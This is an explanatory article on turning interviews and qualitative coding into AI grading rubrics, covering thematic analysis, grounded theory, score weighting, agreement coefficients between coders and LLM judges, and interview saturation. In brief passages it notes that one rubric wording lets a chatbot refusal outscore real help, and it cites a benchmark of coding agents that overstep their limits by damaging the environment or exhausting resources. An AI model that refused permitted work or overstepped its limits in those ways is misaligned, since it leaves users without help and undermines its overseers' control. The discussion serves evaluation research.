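# Building AI evaluation rubrics from interviews and qualitative coding

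## From interview transcript to rubric score

A program can check a language model's solution to an equation against the known answer, and it can check the model's code by running tests. Many requests have no such answer or tests. Two good essays on the same question may have almost no sentences in common, and a reply to someone with chest pain can be accurate but badly organized and mention an ambulance too late. To grade thousands of outputs like these, someone has to decide what counts as good and write that down in a form that a grader can apply.

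Some teams write rubrics without interviews. Others interview the people who will use or judge the outputs, then develop criteria from the transcripts using methods that sociologists and psychologists created for very different purposes. Turning an interview remark into a score of, say, 0.6 takes more steps than it seems to, and people make decisions at every step.

### Rubrics and their arithmetic

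A rubric is a written set of criteria, sometimes weighted, that a grader uses to score an output. The grader can be a person, but is often an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or compare outputs, usually against a rubric. A reward model is a model whose scores are used to train another model, and rubric scores can be used the same way. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats LLM judges and reward models as alternative ways to judge an output on a single criterion.

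The usual score is a weighted sum of those verdicts, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The division makes scores comparable between prompts with different numbers of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula with only positive weights, because it words even criteria about errors so that avoiding the error meets the criterion ("The response avoids misinformation"). The weights are set by hand: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. The paper also tests a version without the formula, in which the judge gives one overall rating based on the whole rubric.

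Other teams calculate scores differently. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that summarize clinical evidence, penalties count in the numerator but not in the denominator, and a negative total becomes zero. A fabricated citation loses 6 points, which outweighs the 5 points earned for getting both the direction and the estimate right. The author drafted those numbers alone, and physicians are still reviewing them. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) weights every criterion within a dimension equally and, on some dimensions, gives half credit for a partial answer and subtracts the same amount for an error. One response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and missed three, so it scored 35.71 out of 100. It would have scored 14.29 if partial answers counted as failures and 57.14 if they counted as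 successes.

*PanCanBench* (2026), a set of questions about pancreatic cancer, avoids that problem by giving full credit or none wherever possible. Each item is a complete sentence that a judge can apply without needing anything else, and it is worth up to ten points according to its clinical and informational importance. The arithmetic is easy in all these cases, but the origin of the criteria and the numbers needs explaining.

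### Interviews and thematic analysis

Take an invented case. A company wants to grade the replies of a chatbot that tutors teenagers in algebra, and an analyst there holds semi-structured interviews. In an interview of this kind the interviewer brings a short list of topics and covers all of them with everyone, but words the questions freely and follows up whatever the speaker raises. A questionnaire gives answers that are easier to compare, at the price of containing only what its designer thought to ask. The analyst talks to students and parents and to no teachers (choice 1), and marks three passages:

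| Speaker | Quotation | Analyst's code | Code another analyst might have used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 15 | "It just gave me the answer. I copied it down and then I couldn't do the next one." | answer handed over | could not do the next problem alone |
| Student, 16 | "It asked what I'd tried so far, which was annoying, but then I saw where I'd gone wrong." | asked for the student's attempt | annoyed at being questioned |
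| Parent | "It explains the part she already knows and rushes the part she's stuck on." | help aimed at the wrong step | explanation too fast |

A code is a short label that an analyst attaches to a passage of text to say what it is about. Thematic analysis is a family of methods for coding text and grouping the codes into themes. In *Using thematic analysis in psychology*, Braun and Clarke (2006) divide the work into six phases and expect the analyst to move back and forth between them.

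The analyst first gets to know the data by reading all of it at least once before coding any of it. If the data is speech, transcribing it is part of this phase and already involves interpretation. Braun and Clarke borrow an example in which punctuation alone changes the meaning. In "I hate it, you know. I do", the words "you know" are only a filler, but if the first sentence ends after "it", they become a claim about what the listener knows.

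The analyst then codes every transcript with equal attention, looking for as many potential patterns as time permits and keeping some of the surrounding text with each extract. In one of Braun and Clarke's extracts, a speaker called Kate says that the paperwork for changing a name is too much like hard work, and that "we" have thought about it half-heartedly. They give the passage two codes, one for the hassle and one for having talked it over with a partner. In the tutoring case, the first student describes both something the chatbot did and something that happened to the student afterwards, and the analyst codes only the chatbot's action (choice 2). The analyst doesn't code the older student's annoyance (choice 3), although a company that worries about students giving up on the product might care about it more than anything else in the table.

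A codebook is the analyst's written list of codes, with definitions, examples and rules for applying them. Coders are the people or models that develop codes, and annotators are those that apply a finished codebook or rubric to new material.

In the third phase, the analyst sorts codes into candidate themes. Braun and Clarke define a theme as a pattern of responses or meanings in the data that matters to the research question. How often a pattern appears does not determine whether it is a theme. Clarke's study of how 26 television talk shows treated lesbian and gay parents had six key themes, which each appeared in between two and 22 shows. The tutoring analyst puts all three codes under one theme, "good help builds on the student's own work", because the chatbot replaced that work in the first passage, asked for it in the second and ignored it in the parent's account (choice 4). Another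 analyst might have grouped the two students' codes under a theme about the value of struggle and put the parent's complaint under pacing.

The fourth phase is review. The analyst rereads the extracts under each theme to check that they form a coherent pattern, then rereads the entire data set to check that the themes fit it, merging, splitting or dropping themes as needed. Three quotations would not be enough to support a theme in a real study, since Braun and Clarke count relying on a few vivid examples as a sign of poor analysis. In the fifth phase, the analyst defines and names each theme. A theme needs more work if the analyst cannot describe its scope and content in a couple of sentences. The sixth phase is the write-up, which uses extracts as evidence.

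The third phase of this scheme was called "searching for themes" in 2006. Braun and Clarke later renamed it "generating initial themes", as they explain in *Everything changes… well some things do*, because readers had assumed that themes already exist in the data. In their view, an analyst creates themes, and the analyst's training and values shape them. Two competent analysts can therefore arrive at different themes from the same transcripts without either having made a mistake. This is acceptable in a study meant to offer an interpretation, but it is more of a problem when the themes will be turned into a grading standard.

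Braun and Clarke also distinguish a theme, which has one uniting idea, from a topic summary. "Barriers to clothing shopping" for disabled people is a topic summary that lists missing ramps, narrow aisles and high shelves, whereas a theme is an idea that connects them, such as ableism in the built environment. Their own branch of the method, which they now call reflexive thematic analysis, requires themes of this kind. A rubric writer may reasonably disagree, since a list of barriers is easier to turn into checkable criteria than an idea about ableism. Annotators who never saw the transcripts also have to be able to apply the rubric, so rubric writing is closer to the branches of thematic analysis that use a codebook. Braun and Clarke distinguish those branches from their own and warn against simply blending the two.

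### Grounded theory

An analyst can run a thematic analysis on transcripts someone else collected, but grounded theory ties data collection to analysis. The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced it in 1967 as a way to build a theory from data. In *Grounded Theory Research*, Corbin and Strauss (1990) require analysis to start with the first piece of data, because researchers use the results to guide the next interview.

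In open coding, the analyst breaks the data into incidents and gives each a conceptual label. In Corbin and Strauss's example, a patient describes spreading out the morning's activities, with a rest between shaving and bathing, and the analyst labels this "pacing". The analyst labels other patients' remarks "self-medicating" and "watching one's diet", and groups all three labels in a more abstract category, strategies for controlling one's own illness. The analyst then has to find out how much knowledge the strategies take, under what conditions people use them, and what happens when they do.

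Throughout this process, the analyst uses constant comparison, which means comparing each new incident with earlier ones that have the same code. If they differ, the analyst may split the code. Suppose another student says the tutoring chatbot gave the answer straight away, and that this was right because the student had finished the problem and only wanted to check it. The code "answer handed over" now covers two incidents with opposite results, so the analyst splits it into answers that replace an attempt and answers that confirm one.

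In axial coding, the analyst relates a category to its conditions, its context, the actions people take and the consequences, and tests those relations against new data. In Corbin and Strauss's example, an analyst supposes that nurses comfort cancer patients in pain with touch and soothing talk as well as medication. When a nurse does not, the analyst keeps the hypothesis and asks what was different that time. In the tutoring case, the relation might be that if the student has not yet made an attempt (condition) and the chatbot states the answer (action), the student cannot do the next problem (consequence).

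To test an idea about a category, the analyst uses theoretical sampling, which means choosing new cases for what they can reveal about the category rather than to represent a population. A researcher studying how intense nurses' work is would go to both an intensive care unit and home care, since the intensity should differ. An analyst studying tutoring would look for students checking finished homework and students cramming the night before a test, and would continue until further interviews added nothing new, a point called saturation. Late in the study, the analyst uses selective coding to tie the categories to one core category.

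Thematic analysis yields patterns of meaning, while grounded theory is supposed to yield an explanation that includes the conditions under which it holds. For a rubric, the theme about the student's own work suggests a criterion such as "leaves the final answer to the student". A full grounded theory analysis would add the condition "unless the student has already finished an attempt".

Researchers often don't follow grounded theory all the way through. Corbin and Strauss complained of people who claimed the method after using only some of its procedures, and Braun and Clarke describe a grounded theory "lite", a set of coding procedures much like thematic analysis. They were writing about qualitative research in general, but many AI papers also borrow the coding steps without doing theoretical sampling or developing a theory. Coding a fixed batch of transcripts is fine, but it produces categories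 without a tested account of when each one applies.

### From theme to score

The tutoring analyst, who has only the theme, writes two yes-or-no criteria:

- The response addresses the step at which the student reports being stuck. (Weight 3)
- The response leaves the final answer for the student to work out. (Weight 2)

The criterion about the sticking point comes from the parent's complaint, and the one about the final answer comes from the younger student's story. No criterion comes from the older student's remark, because many students type out their attempt unprompted and asking about it would only annoy them (choice 5). The weights are a guess (choice 6), since nobody in the interviews compared the two faults and the analyst never asked anyone to.

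Now a student writes that they are solving 3x + 5 = 20, have got as far as 3x = 15 and don't know what to do next. The chatbot explains that dividing both sides by 3 undoes the multiplication, and adds that x = 5. An LLM judge marks the criterion about the sticking point as met and the one about the final answer as not met:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3 \times 1 + 2 \times 0}{3 + 2} = 0.6$$

An analyst with the opposite priorities would swap the weights, and the same reply would score 0.4. An analyst who preferred penalties (choice 7) might follow *EvidenceAgentBench* by keeping the 3 points for the sticking point and subtracting 2 for stating the answer, which gives (3 − 2)/3, or 0.33. Under the cancer-care scheme, the reply would get 50 points out of 100 if the judge recorded giving away the answer as an omission, and 25 if as an error.

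The positive wording also rewards refusals. A chatbot that replies "I can't help with that" has left the final answer for the student to work out, so it earns 2 of 5 points, or 0.4, without helping. With the weights swapped, the refusal scores 0.6 and beats the useful explanation. With the penalty wording, it scores zero. *PanCanBench* tests each question's rubric on several AI-generated responses to see whether the items are clear, and a similar test that included a refusal would quickly expose the flaw.

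### The measurement chain

Political scientists have long had to score contested concepts such as democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) describes four levels in moving from a concept to a score. The first is the background concept, the full range of meanings that people associate with the idea. The second is the systematized concept, the specific formulation that one group of researchers adopts. The third is the scoring procedure they devise, and the fourth is the scores they get by applying it to cases. Odd scores can then lead researchers to revise the procedure or the concept.

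In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply a variant of this chain to generative AI. They call the scoring procedure the "measurement instrument", and their running example is text that demeans social groups.

| Level | Demeaning text, after Wallach and colleagues | The tutoring chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All social groups, and all definitions of text that demeans them | Everything people mean by good tutoring |
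| Systematized concept | Specific linguistic patterns aimed at chosen groups, such as equating a group with an animal | Help that builds on the student's own work, seen in whether a reply addresses the sticking point and leaves the answer open |
| Instrument | Annotators, guidelines with examples and counterexamples, a rule for adding up the counts | Two worded criteria, their weights, the LLM judge and its prompt, the formula |
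| Score | Number of such patterns in an output | 0.6 |

Interviews and coding mainly help researchers move from the background concept to the systematized one. The transcripts sample what people mean by good tutoring, and the codes and themes narrow those meanings. Adcock and Collier advise researchers to justify this narrowing by the purpose of the study, not by claiming that the concept itself rules out the alternatives. They also want more than a one-sentence definition, which is all the tutoring theme has so far. That definition leaves open whether a wrong attempt or a guess counts as the student's own work.

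A codebook would have to include answers to those questions. Its definitions and examples would also supply part of the next link, because annotators need them. The rest of the instrument comes from elsewhere, since the three interviews contain nothing about weights, the choice of judge or the treatment of penalties. Those choices moved the score of a single reply between 0.25 and 0.6.

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models. Both come with only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves, for instance, whether a true generalization counts as one. An explicit systematized concept lets people who will never read a judge's prompt debate what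 the judge should measure. A teacher shown the tutoring theme might object that beginners learn a lot from fully worked solutions. Improving the judge could not resolve that objection, because it is to the concept itself.

Adcock and Collier separate that sort of dispute from the question of measurement quality, which concerns only how well the scores capture the systematized concept. Reliability concerns random error. If a judge gives the same reply 0.6 today and 0 tomorrow, the scores are unreliable, and agreement coefficients are one way to detect this. Validity, in the sense Adcock and Collier adopt, concerns systematic error. A judge that gives every refusal 0.4 is consistent, but the score is still wrong as a measure of help that builds on the student's own work.

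## What agreement between coders shows

Researchers making or using a rubric can measure agreement among coders who are still developing codes, among annotators who apply a finished codebook or rubric, or between an LLM judge and people who graded the same outputs. They often call all three inter-rater reliability, but a score that would be alarming at one stage can be harmless at another.

### Coders, annotators and judges

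In the tutoring interviews, one analyst could code a complaint as "answer handed over" and another as "could not do the next problem alone," even if both did good work.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), an interview study about the structured arguments engineers use to justify trust in a system, measured such differences. Analysts gave each line of a transcript between one and three codes, and could add new codes as they went. The agreement on a line was the number of codes both analysts chose divided by the number of different codes chosen by either. If one analyst chose A, B and C and the other chose B and D, the line scored 1/4. The team averaged the scores over all lines, first after the analysts had worked alone and again after they had met to discuss their results.

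On the three tutoring passages, the two analysts would score 0 before a meeting and perhaps 1 after it. The rise would show that they had talked each other into the same codes. *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research* (McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte, 2019) distinguishes agreement, which coders reach by discussing and reconciling their differences, from reliability, which they establish by independently giving the same code to the same text. According to Virginia Tech's teaching page *Path A — Inter-Rater Reliability*, a team that built its codebook by consensus therefore cannot calculate a reliability coefficient from that work. Its members first have to code fresh material separately.

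*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how developers handle code changes written by AI, coded its open-ended responses in roughly this order. Two researchers independently read a random sample of 100 responses, compared their categories and merged them into a codebook with descriptions and decision rules. They then applied the codebook separately to the remaining responses and measured their agreement. Disagreement at this stage matters more than disagreement before the codebook existed, because if two people who wrote a rule together still read it differently, someone who didn't help write it will probably do worse.

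Researchers use people's labels as the reference when they evaluate an LLM judge, so they tend to count every mismatch as the judge's error. But the people may also disagree among themselves, or the rubric may be ambiguous.

### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, is easy to understand and easy to inflate. Two annotators who answer "no" to almost everything will agree on almost everything, even if they never read the texts. Chance-corrected coefficients subtract the agreement that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, the most common one, is

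$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

with $p_o$ for the raw agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If annotators A and B answer "yes" at rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, then

$$p_e = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B).$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Independent raters with the same yes rates would get about 0.

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which has the same form but a different chance term. With two raters and yes-or-no labels it is

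$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = 2q(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{p_A + p_B}{2}.$$

Gwet argues that raters guess only when they are unsure how to classify an item, so chance cannot explain most of the agreement on easy items. AC1's chance term is at most 0.5 and shrinks as one label becomes more common, while kappa's grows towards 1.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if everyone's labels were pooled and reassigned at random. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* explains that, with two raters and no missing labels, alpha equals an older coefficient, Scott's pi, plus a small upward adjustment that shrinks as the sample grows.

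Suppose two annotators check 100 texts for a fault and disagree on ten of them, with each annotator saying "yes" alone on five. The coefficients depend heavily on how common the fault is:

| | Both yes | Both no | Split | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare fault | 5 | 85 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Common fault | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

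When the fault is rare, each annotator marks 10 of 100 texts "yes". Kappa's chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so with observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.44. AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18)/0.82, or 0.88. When the fault is common, chance agreement is 0.5 for both coefficients, and both are 0.80.

When the fault is rare, the annotators are worse at agreeing on which texts have it. B confirms only five of the ten texts that A marks "yes", compared with 45 of 50 when the fault is common. Statisticians call the drop in kappa a paradox because the annotators disagree on just as many texts in both cases. But if the rare fault is a fabricated citation, a team may care far more about the ten texts that A marked than about the other 90.

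### When almost every label is "no"

AC1 has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when raters never agree that a category applies. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which Gwet co-authored, tested both coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorders in Thailand. In one pair of raters, one diagnosed dependent personality disorder in one of ten patients and the other diagnosed it in none, so they never agreed that anyone had the disorder. Raw agreement was 90%, kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. The paper treats such results as evidence in favour of AC1, because AC1 stays close to the raw agreement.

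An LLM judge could get the same result without reading the outputs. If people find a violation in 10 of 100 outputs and the judge always answers "no", kappa is 0 and AC1 is again 0.89. AC1 reasonably describes how often two raters agree overall, but it is a poor guide to whether a judge can catch a rare fault. Publishing the four counts (both yes, both no, only the first rater yes, and only the second rater yes) would let readers see how many violations the judge caught.

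Small samples make the problem worse. Another pair in the Thai study agreed about antisocial personality disorder in 17 of 19 patients, with a kappa of 0.44 and a standard error of 0.33. With an error that large, the true agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to almost perfect.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, reports kappa between human annotators and an LLM judge, Gemini-3-Flash. Kappa was 0.85 for violations involving file reading and 0.37 for instruction following, but −0.01 for damage to the computing environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to those violations being rare.

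A rare label can lower kappa, but rarity alone cannot make it negative. With yes-or-no labels, kappa is negative only if two raters share fewer "yes" labels than expected from independent raters with the same rates. If a person flags one of 100 runs and the judge flags a different one, they agree on 98 runs, AC1 is 0.98 and kappa is −0.01. Two flagged runs are far too few to conclude that the judge is unreliable, but they also provide no evidence that it can find violations. To test that, the team would have to collect more violations on purpose, and kappa on that enriched sample would no longer describe agreement in ordinary use.

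*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence. It leaves out kappa itself because its validation sets were lopsided by design. With two categories, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it would be 0.80 for both the rare and the common fault. PABAK is a consistent choice, but it adds no information to the raw percentage.

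Verbal labels for these numbers deserve little weight. Many researchers call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial", following a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, who called their own divisions "clearly arbitrary", as McDonald and colleagues point out. Krippendorff's customary minimum for alpha is 0.800, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The labels are even less meaningful when one scale is used for different coefficients. When one pair of Thai raters assessed patients for schizoid personality disorder, their agreement on the same patients was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.752).

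### Agreement between a judge and people

A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators, and classed a judge as human-like if its average kappa with people was within one standard deviation of that figure. The judges that passed scored between 0.781 and 0.816. A kappa of 0.6 would look poor against this baseline, but it would be about as high as could be expected on a task where people reach only 0.6 with each other.

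*BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, likewise treats the reliability of human graders as the ceiling for an AI judge. It also uses several statistics, because each can miss a problem that another reveals. An AI judge that gives every answer two points less than people do correlates perfectly with them and ranks systems in the same order, but it fails students whom people would pass. The average size of the gap reveals this strictness, and kappa on the pass/fail decision shows whether it changes who passes.

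High overall agreement on a rubric can hide a criterion with unreliable scores. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa ranged from 0.56 for Kimi to 0.75 for Gemini. A majority vote of all three judges reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. On individual criteria, the vote's kappa ranged from 0.97 for "No Referral" down to 0.34 for "Embellishes".

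A judge's agreement with itself is much weaker evidence than agreement between coders. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges whose repeated ratings have an alpha above 0.95 even though the order of the two answers strongly affects their verdicts. A judge that always picked the answer shown first would agree with itself perfectly if the order stayed the same, but its verdicts would be useless because they wouldn't depend on the quality of the answers.

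### The dispute over subjectivity

All these coefficients assume that raters ought to agree. Qualitative researchers are divided over whether that is so when people code interviews.

In coding reliability approaches, researchers define codes early, often before the analysis, and write them into a codebook. Several coders then apply the codebook, and the team checks that they agree. *Using a Blended Approach to Thematic Analysis* explains that this is meant to limit the influence of any one person's biases. It is easy to see why agreement matters when a study reports numbers. If a paper says that 12 of 20 parents complained about pacing, but a second coder would have counted six, the finding depends on who did the coding.

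Braun and Clarke (2024), in *A critical review of the reporting of reflexive thematic analysis*, reject agreement between coders as a test for their own method, reflexive thematic analysis. On this view, a high kappa shows only that two people have learned to read in the same way. In this method, the analyst's knowledge and experience are a resource. An analyst who has taught algebra may notice things in a student's remark that a software engineer would miss, and requiring the two to agree would remove what the teacher had to offer.

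Braun and Clarke object to reliability checks in only some forms of thematic analysis, and they advise researchers to choose a form that suits the study's purpose. They also describe methods that use a structured codebook without treating coding accuracy as the main sign of quality. One is framework analysis, developed for applied policy work where the information needs are known in advance. They thought several of the 31 health papers they reviewed would have been better off with a similar method.

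McDonald and colleagues reach a similar position from a review of research on human-computer interaction. They recommend a reliability coefficient when:

- several coders divide a large data set between them
- coders apply categories that the team fixed in advance
- the findings depend on how often a code appears
- other researchers will reuse the codebook

McDonald's team advises against calculating a coefficient of agreement between coders when codes are only a step towards themes, or when one researcher has expertise that nobody else on the team shares. The team adds that grounded theory rarely needs a coefficient, because its codes are interim products used to develop a theory, which the researcher tests against new cases. The Virginia Tech page also states that not every study should report a coefficient, citing O'Connor and Joffe (2020) and McDonald's team.

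Of 251 qualitative papers from 2016 to 2018 that described their analysis, 139 mentioned some process of reaching agreement, but only 32 reported inter-rater reliability. Ten of the 27 papers that mentioned a codebook reported it, compared with 4 of the 65 that named thematic analysis. Researchers in the field were therefore already following roughly this division, though few explained why.

### What agreement means for a rubric

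The argument for measuring agreement is strong once the criteria exist, because other people and models will apply the rubric, often thousands of times. For example, a rubric might include the criterion "The response leaves the final answer for the student to work out", and a chatbot might end its explanation with "Now work out 15 ÷ 3." One annotator marks the criterion as met because the reply never states that x = 5. Another marks it as not met because all that remains is a division the student learned years ago. If the reply also addresses the sticking point, it scores 1.0 with the first annotator and 0.6 with the second. This difference of perspective isn't useful to anyone, so the criterion needs a rule about how much work has to remain.

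McDonald and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no coding probably needs only one coder. That is sensible for their example, checking whether a paper mentions a practice, but would be bad advice for most rubrics, because a criterion can have a yes-or-no answer and still take a lot of interpretation. They say elsewhere that reliability matters more when coding takes more interpretation.

Braun and Clarke have the better argument before the criteria exist. The older tutoring student found it annoying when the chatbot asked about earlier attempts. If two analysts had been required to agree on codes from the start, they might well have coded the question as helpful and left out the annoyance. The team can only decide later whether annoyance belongs in the rubric if somebody has coded it.

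Annotators can also reach high agreement when applying codes because they were trained alike. McDonald and colleagues discussed the rules for including papers in their own review, and two of them then agreed on all of the first 30. On the next 70 they disagreed about seven, which gave a kappa of 0.85. This is good practice for dividing up work, but it shows how consistently two people apply rules they have discussed, not how an outsider would apply the written rules. A harder test for a rubric is to give it to annotators who took no part in the discussions, preferably including some with a different background, such as teachers.

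Another way to raise agreement is to remove or replace the criteria people disagree about. Suppose annotators often differ on whether a reply addresses the step where the student is stuck, and the team replaces this criterion with "The response repeats the student's equation." Agreement would become almost perfect, but a reply that repeated the equation and then explained the wrong step would now pass, even though explaining the wrong step was the parent's original complaint. In the psychosis study, dropping "Embellishes" would also raise the average agreement across criteria, but the rubric would no longer measure whether a chatbot elaborates on a disturbed user's beliefs. Teams that report a coefficient should therefore also report which criteria they removed or reworded to get it.

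### Memos, audit trails and negative cases

Researchers who don't use an agreement coefficient can open their work to criticism in other ways. They can write reflexive memos during the analysis, recording their assumptions, doubts and reasons for changing a code. They can keep an audit trail of successive versions of the codebook and the decisions behind them, so that someone else can trace a criterion back to the passages it came from. They can also search for negative cases, which are data that contradict a theme, and then revise the theme or limit its scope.

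*When Antibiotics Are Refused*, an interview study in Jordan, combined several of these practices. One researcher led the coding, and a second read six early transcripts and discussed them with the first. When they read a passage differently, they reconsidered their assumptions and the boundaries of codes. The second reader's job was not to verify the codes, and the researchers chose not to calculate a reliability statistic. The wider team discussed cases that did not fit the developing themes, and memos and successive maps of the themes recorded how the analysis changed.

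These practices can reveal faults that no agreement coefficient would show. For example, two annotators can agree that the chatbot gave the final answer and both mark the reply down, even though it was right for a student who only wanted to check a finished problem. An analyst who searched the interviews for such cases could write the exception into the criterion.

Memos can also be uninformative. *Performing Rigor* (McDonald and Seberger, 2026) examines how 919 publications cite the 2019 guidelines on reliability. It argues that reflexivity risks becoming a routine in which researchers disclose their identity or defend their procedure without showing how they arrived at an interpretation. It proposes "generative reflexivity", which traces how the researchers came to understand the data. For the tutoring rubric, "the analyst used to be a teacher" would be a weak memo. A useful one would record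 that the analyst left out a criterion about asking for the student's attempt because many students type it unprompted. A reader can check that reason against the chat logs and disagree with it.

### Comparing each coder with a pool

Teams that want numbers while they are still developing codes can also combine all the coders' codes into a pool and compare each coder with it. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024) present this method in *A Computational Method for Measuring "Open Codes" in Qualitative Analysis*. It does not treat differences between coders as errors.

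The merging takes several steps. Software first joins codes whose labels mean nearly the same, such as "User Feedback" and "Feedback from User". A language model then writes a definition of each code from its label and the passages the coder attached to it, and the software merges again using both labels and definitions. A last stage repeats this with a looser threshold until nothing more can be merged. Chen's team then calculates four measures for each coder:

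- **Coverage** is how much of the pool the coder found. Codes that more coders found count for more.
- **Overlap** is a similar calculation that leaves out the coder's own contribution to the pool, so it reflects what the others found.
- **Novelty** is how much the coder found that nobody else did.
- **Divergence** is how far the coder's spread of codes differs from that of the rest of the team.

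In the tutoring case, "annoyed at being questioned" would add to one analyst's novelty but would count as a disagreement in the line-by-line score.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 127 messages between teachers and the designers of a physics-learning program. Four people coded the messages, as did one language model under four prompts. Merging only identical labels left about 1,500 codes, and the full procedure removed about 650 of those. The highest- and lowest-ranked coders were the same whichever of four language models did the merging, although Gemini-2.5-Pro merged more aggressively than the others and changed the raw figures.

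The team also built three bad coders on purpose. The first was a model that coded an unrelated, invented conversation. It was easy to detect because its coverage was only 35.6% and its overlap 15.6%, while its divergence rose to 75.7%, from 64.9% for the normal version. The second model had instructions to produce far too many codes, and its coverage (78.7%), overlap and novelty all rose while its divergence barely changed. Chen's team interprets the diminishing gains in novelty as a sign of redundancy, but a project that picked the coder with the highest coverage would reward volume. The third coder had both faults. It produced 1,775 codes, against 514 for the normal version, but its high divergence (76.3%) still distinguished it.

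High divergence is also ambiguous, because it can come from a model that invents things or from a person with a different background who notices what the others overlooked. Someone has to read the codes to find out which. The pooled codes are also limited by the team and its data. Four prompts to one model count as four coders, so a habit of that model can look like a consensus. In the tutoring study, a dozen coders could still produce no codes for how teachers see worked solutions, because nobody interviewed a teacher.

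## How many interviews or records of AI behaviour are enough

In grounded theory, the analyst keeps interviewing until saturation, when further interviews add nothing new. This is hard to plan for when a team has to set a budget before the first interview. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006), Guest, Bunce and Johnson found only seven sources that recommended a number of interviews, and five of those gave no evidence for it.

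Teams that build rubrics for AI systems also have to decide how many traces to read before trusting that their list of faults is reasonably complete. A trace is the full step-by-step record of what an AI system did on a task.

### Counting new codes

Guest's team analysed 60 interviews it had already collected with sex workers, 30 in Ghana and 30 in Nigeria. The interviews covered how women discuss sex and how truthfully people answer researchers' questions about it. Analysts coded the transcripts six at a time, starting with Ghana, and recorded every new code. The first six interviews produced 80 codes and the next six added 20, but the other 18 from Ghana added only nine. The 30 Nigerian interviews added five, one of which was new in substance. The first 12 interviews produced 100 of the final 114 codes, or 88%.

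The codes still missing after twelve interviews were mostly the less common ones. Those interviews had produced 35 of the 36 most common codes but only 82% of the 39 rarest. This matters for a rubric because a complaint that few people make can still be about a serious fault.

Hennink, Kaiser and Marconi (2017), in *Code Saturation Versus Meaning Saturation*, analysed interviews with 25 patients of an HIV clinic for US veterans in Atlanta to learn what keeps patients in care. Sixteen of the patients had stopped attending. The first interview produced 24 of the 45 codes. The first nine produced 91% of them, and the other 16 interviews added four codes. Hennink's team calls this code saturation.

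The team then followed nine of the codes through all 25 interviews to find when each reached what the team calls meaning saturation, the point at which people stop adding new aspects to a code. The code "feel well" reached it by the fourth interview, but "disclosure" took 17 interviews and "HIV stigma" took 24. "Responsibility for health" was still gaining new aspects in the last interview.

A rubric writer needs something close to meaning saturation, because a criterion must include its exceptions as well as its name. In the tutoring study, the code "answer handed over" came up almost immediately, but the exception for students who only want to check a finished problem might take another dozen interviews to appear. A team that stopped at code saturation could write criteria that seem sensible but penalize good replies.

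In *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research*, Hennink and Kaiser (2022) reviewed 23 articles on saturation, 17 of which used real data. Apart from a few outliers, interview studies reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, with an average of 12 to 13. The range is surprisingly narrow, but 14 of the 16 articles they compared were about health, and 18 of the 22 data sets came from homogeneous groups, such as patients with the same disease. They also had to make some generous judgements. For example, they count one study of 14 interviews as reaching saturation at the fourteenth, although according to Hennink's 2017 paper the same study did not reach it overall.

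The number of interviews needed also depends on how complete the list of codes has to be. Squire and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, reanalysed five studies that used web-based interviews and had codebooks of 200 to 657 codes. Finding 90% of the codes took 15 to 23 interviews, and finding all of them took 30 to 67. In each study, the last new code appeared in or near the final interview, so more interviews would probably have produced more codes.

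All these percentages are shares of the codes that a study eventually found. If none of the 60 women in Ghana and Nigeria mentioned a concern, it isn't among the 114 codes, so its absence doesn't lower the 88%.

### Why homogeneous samples saturate early

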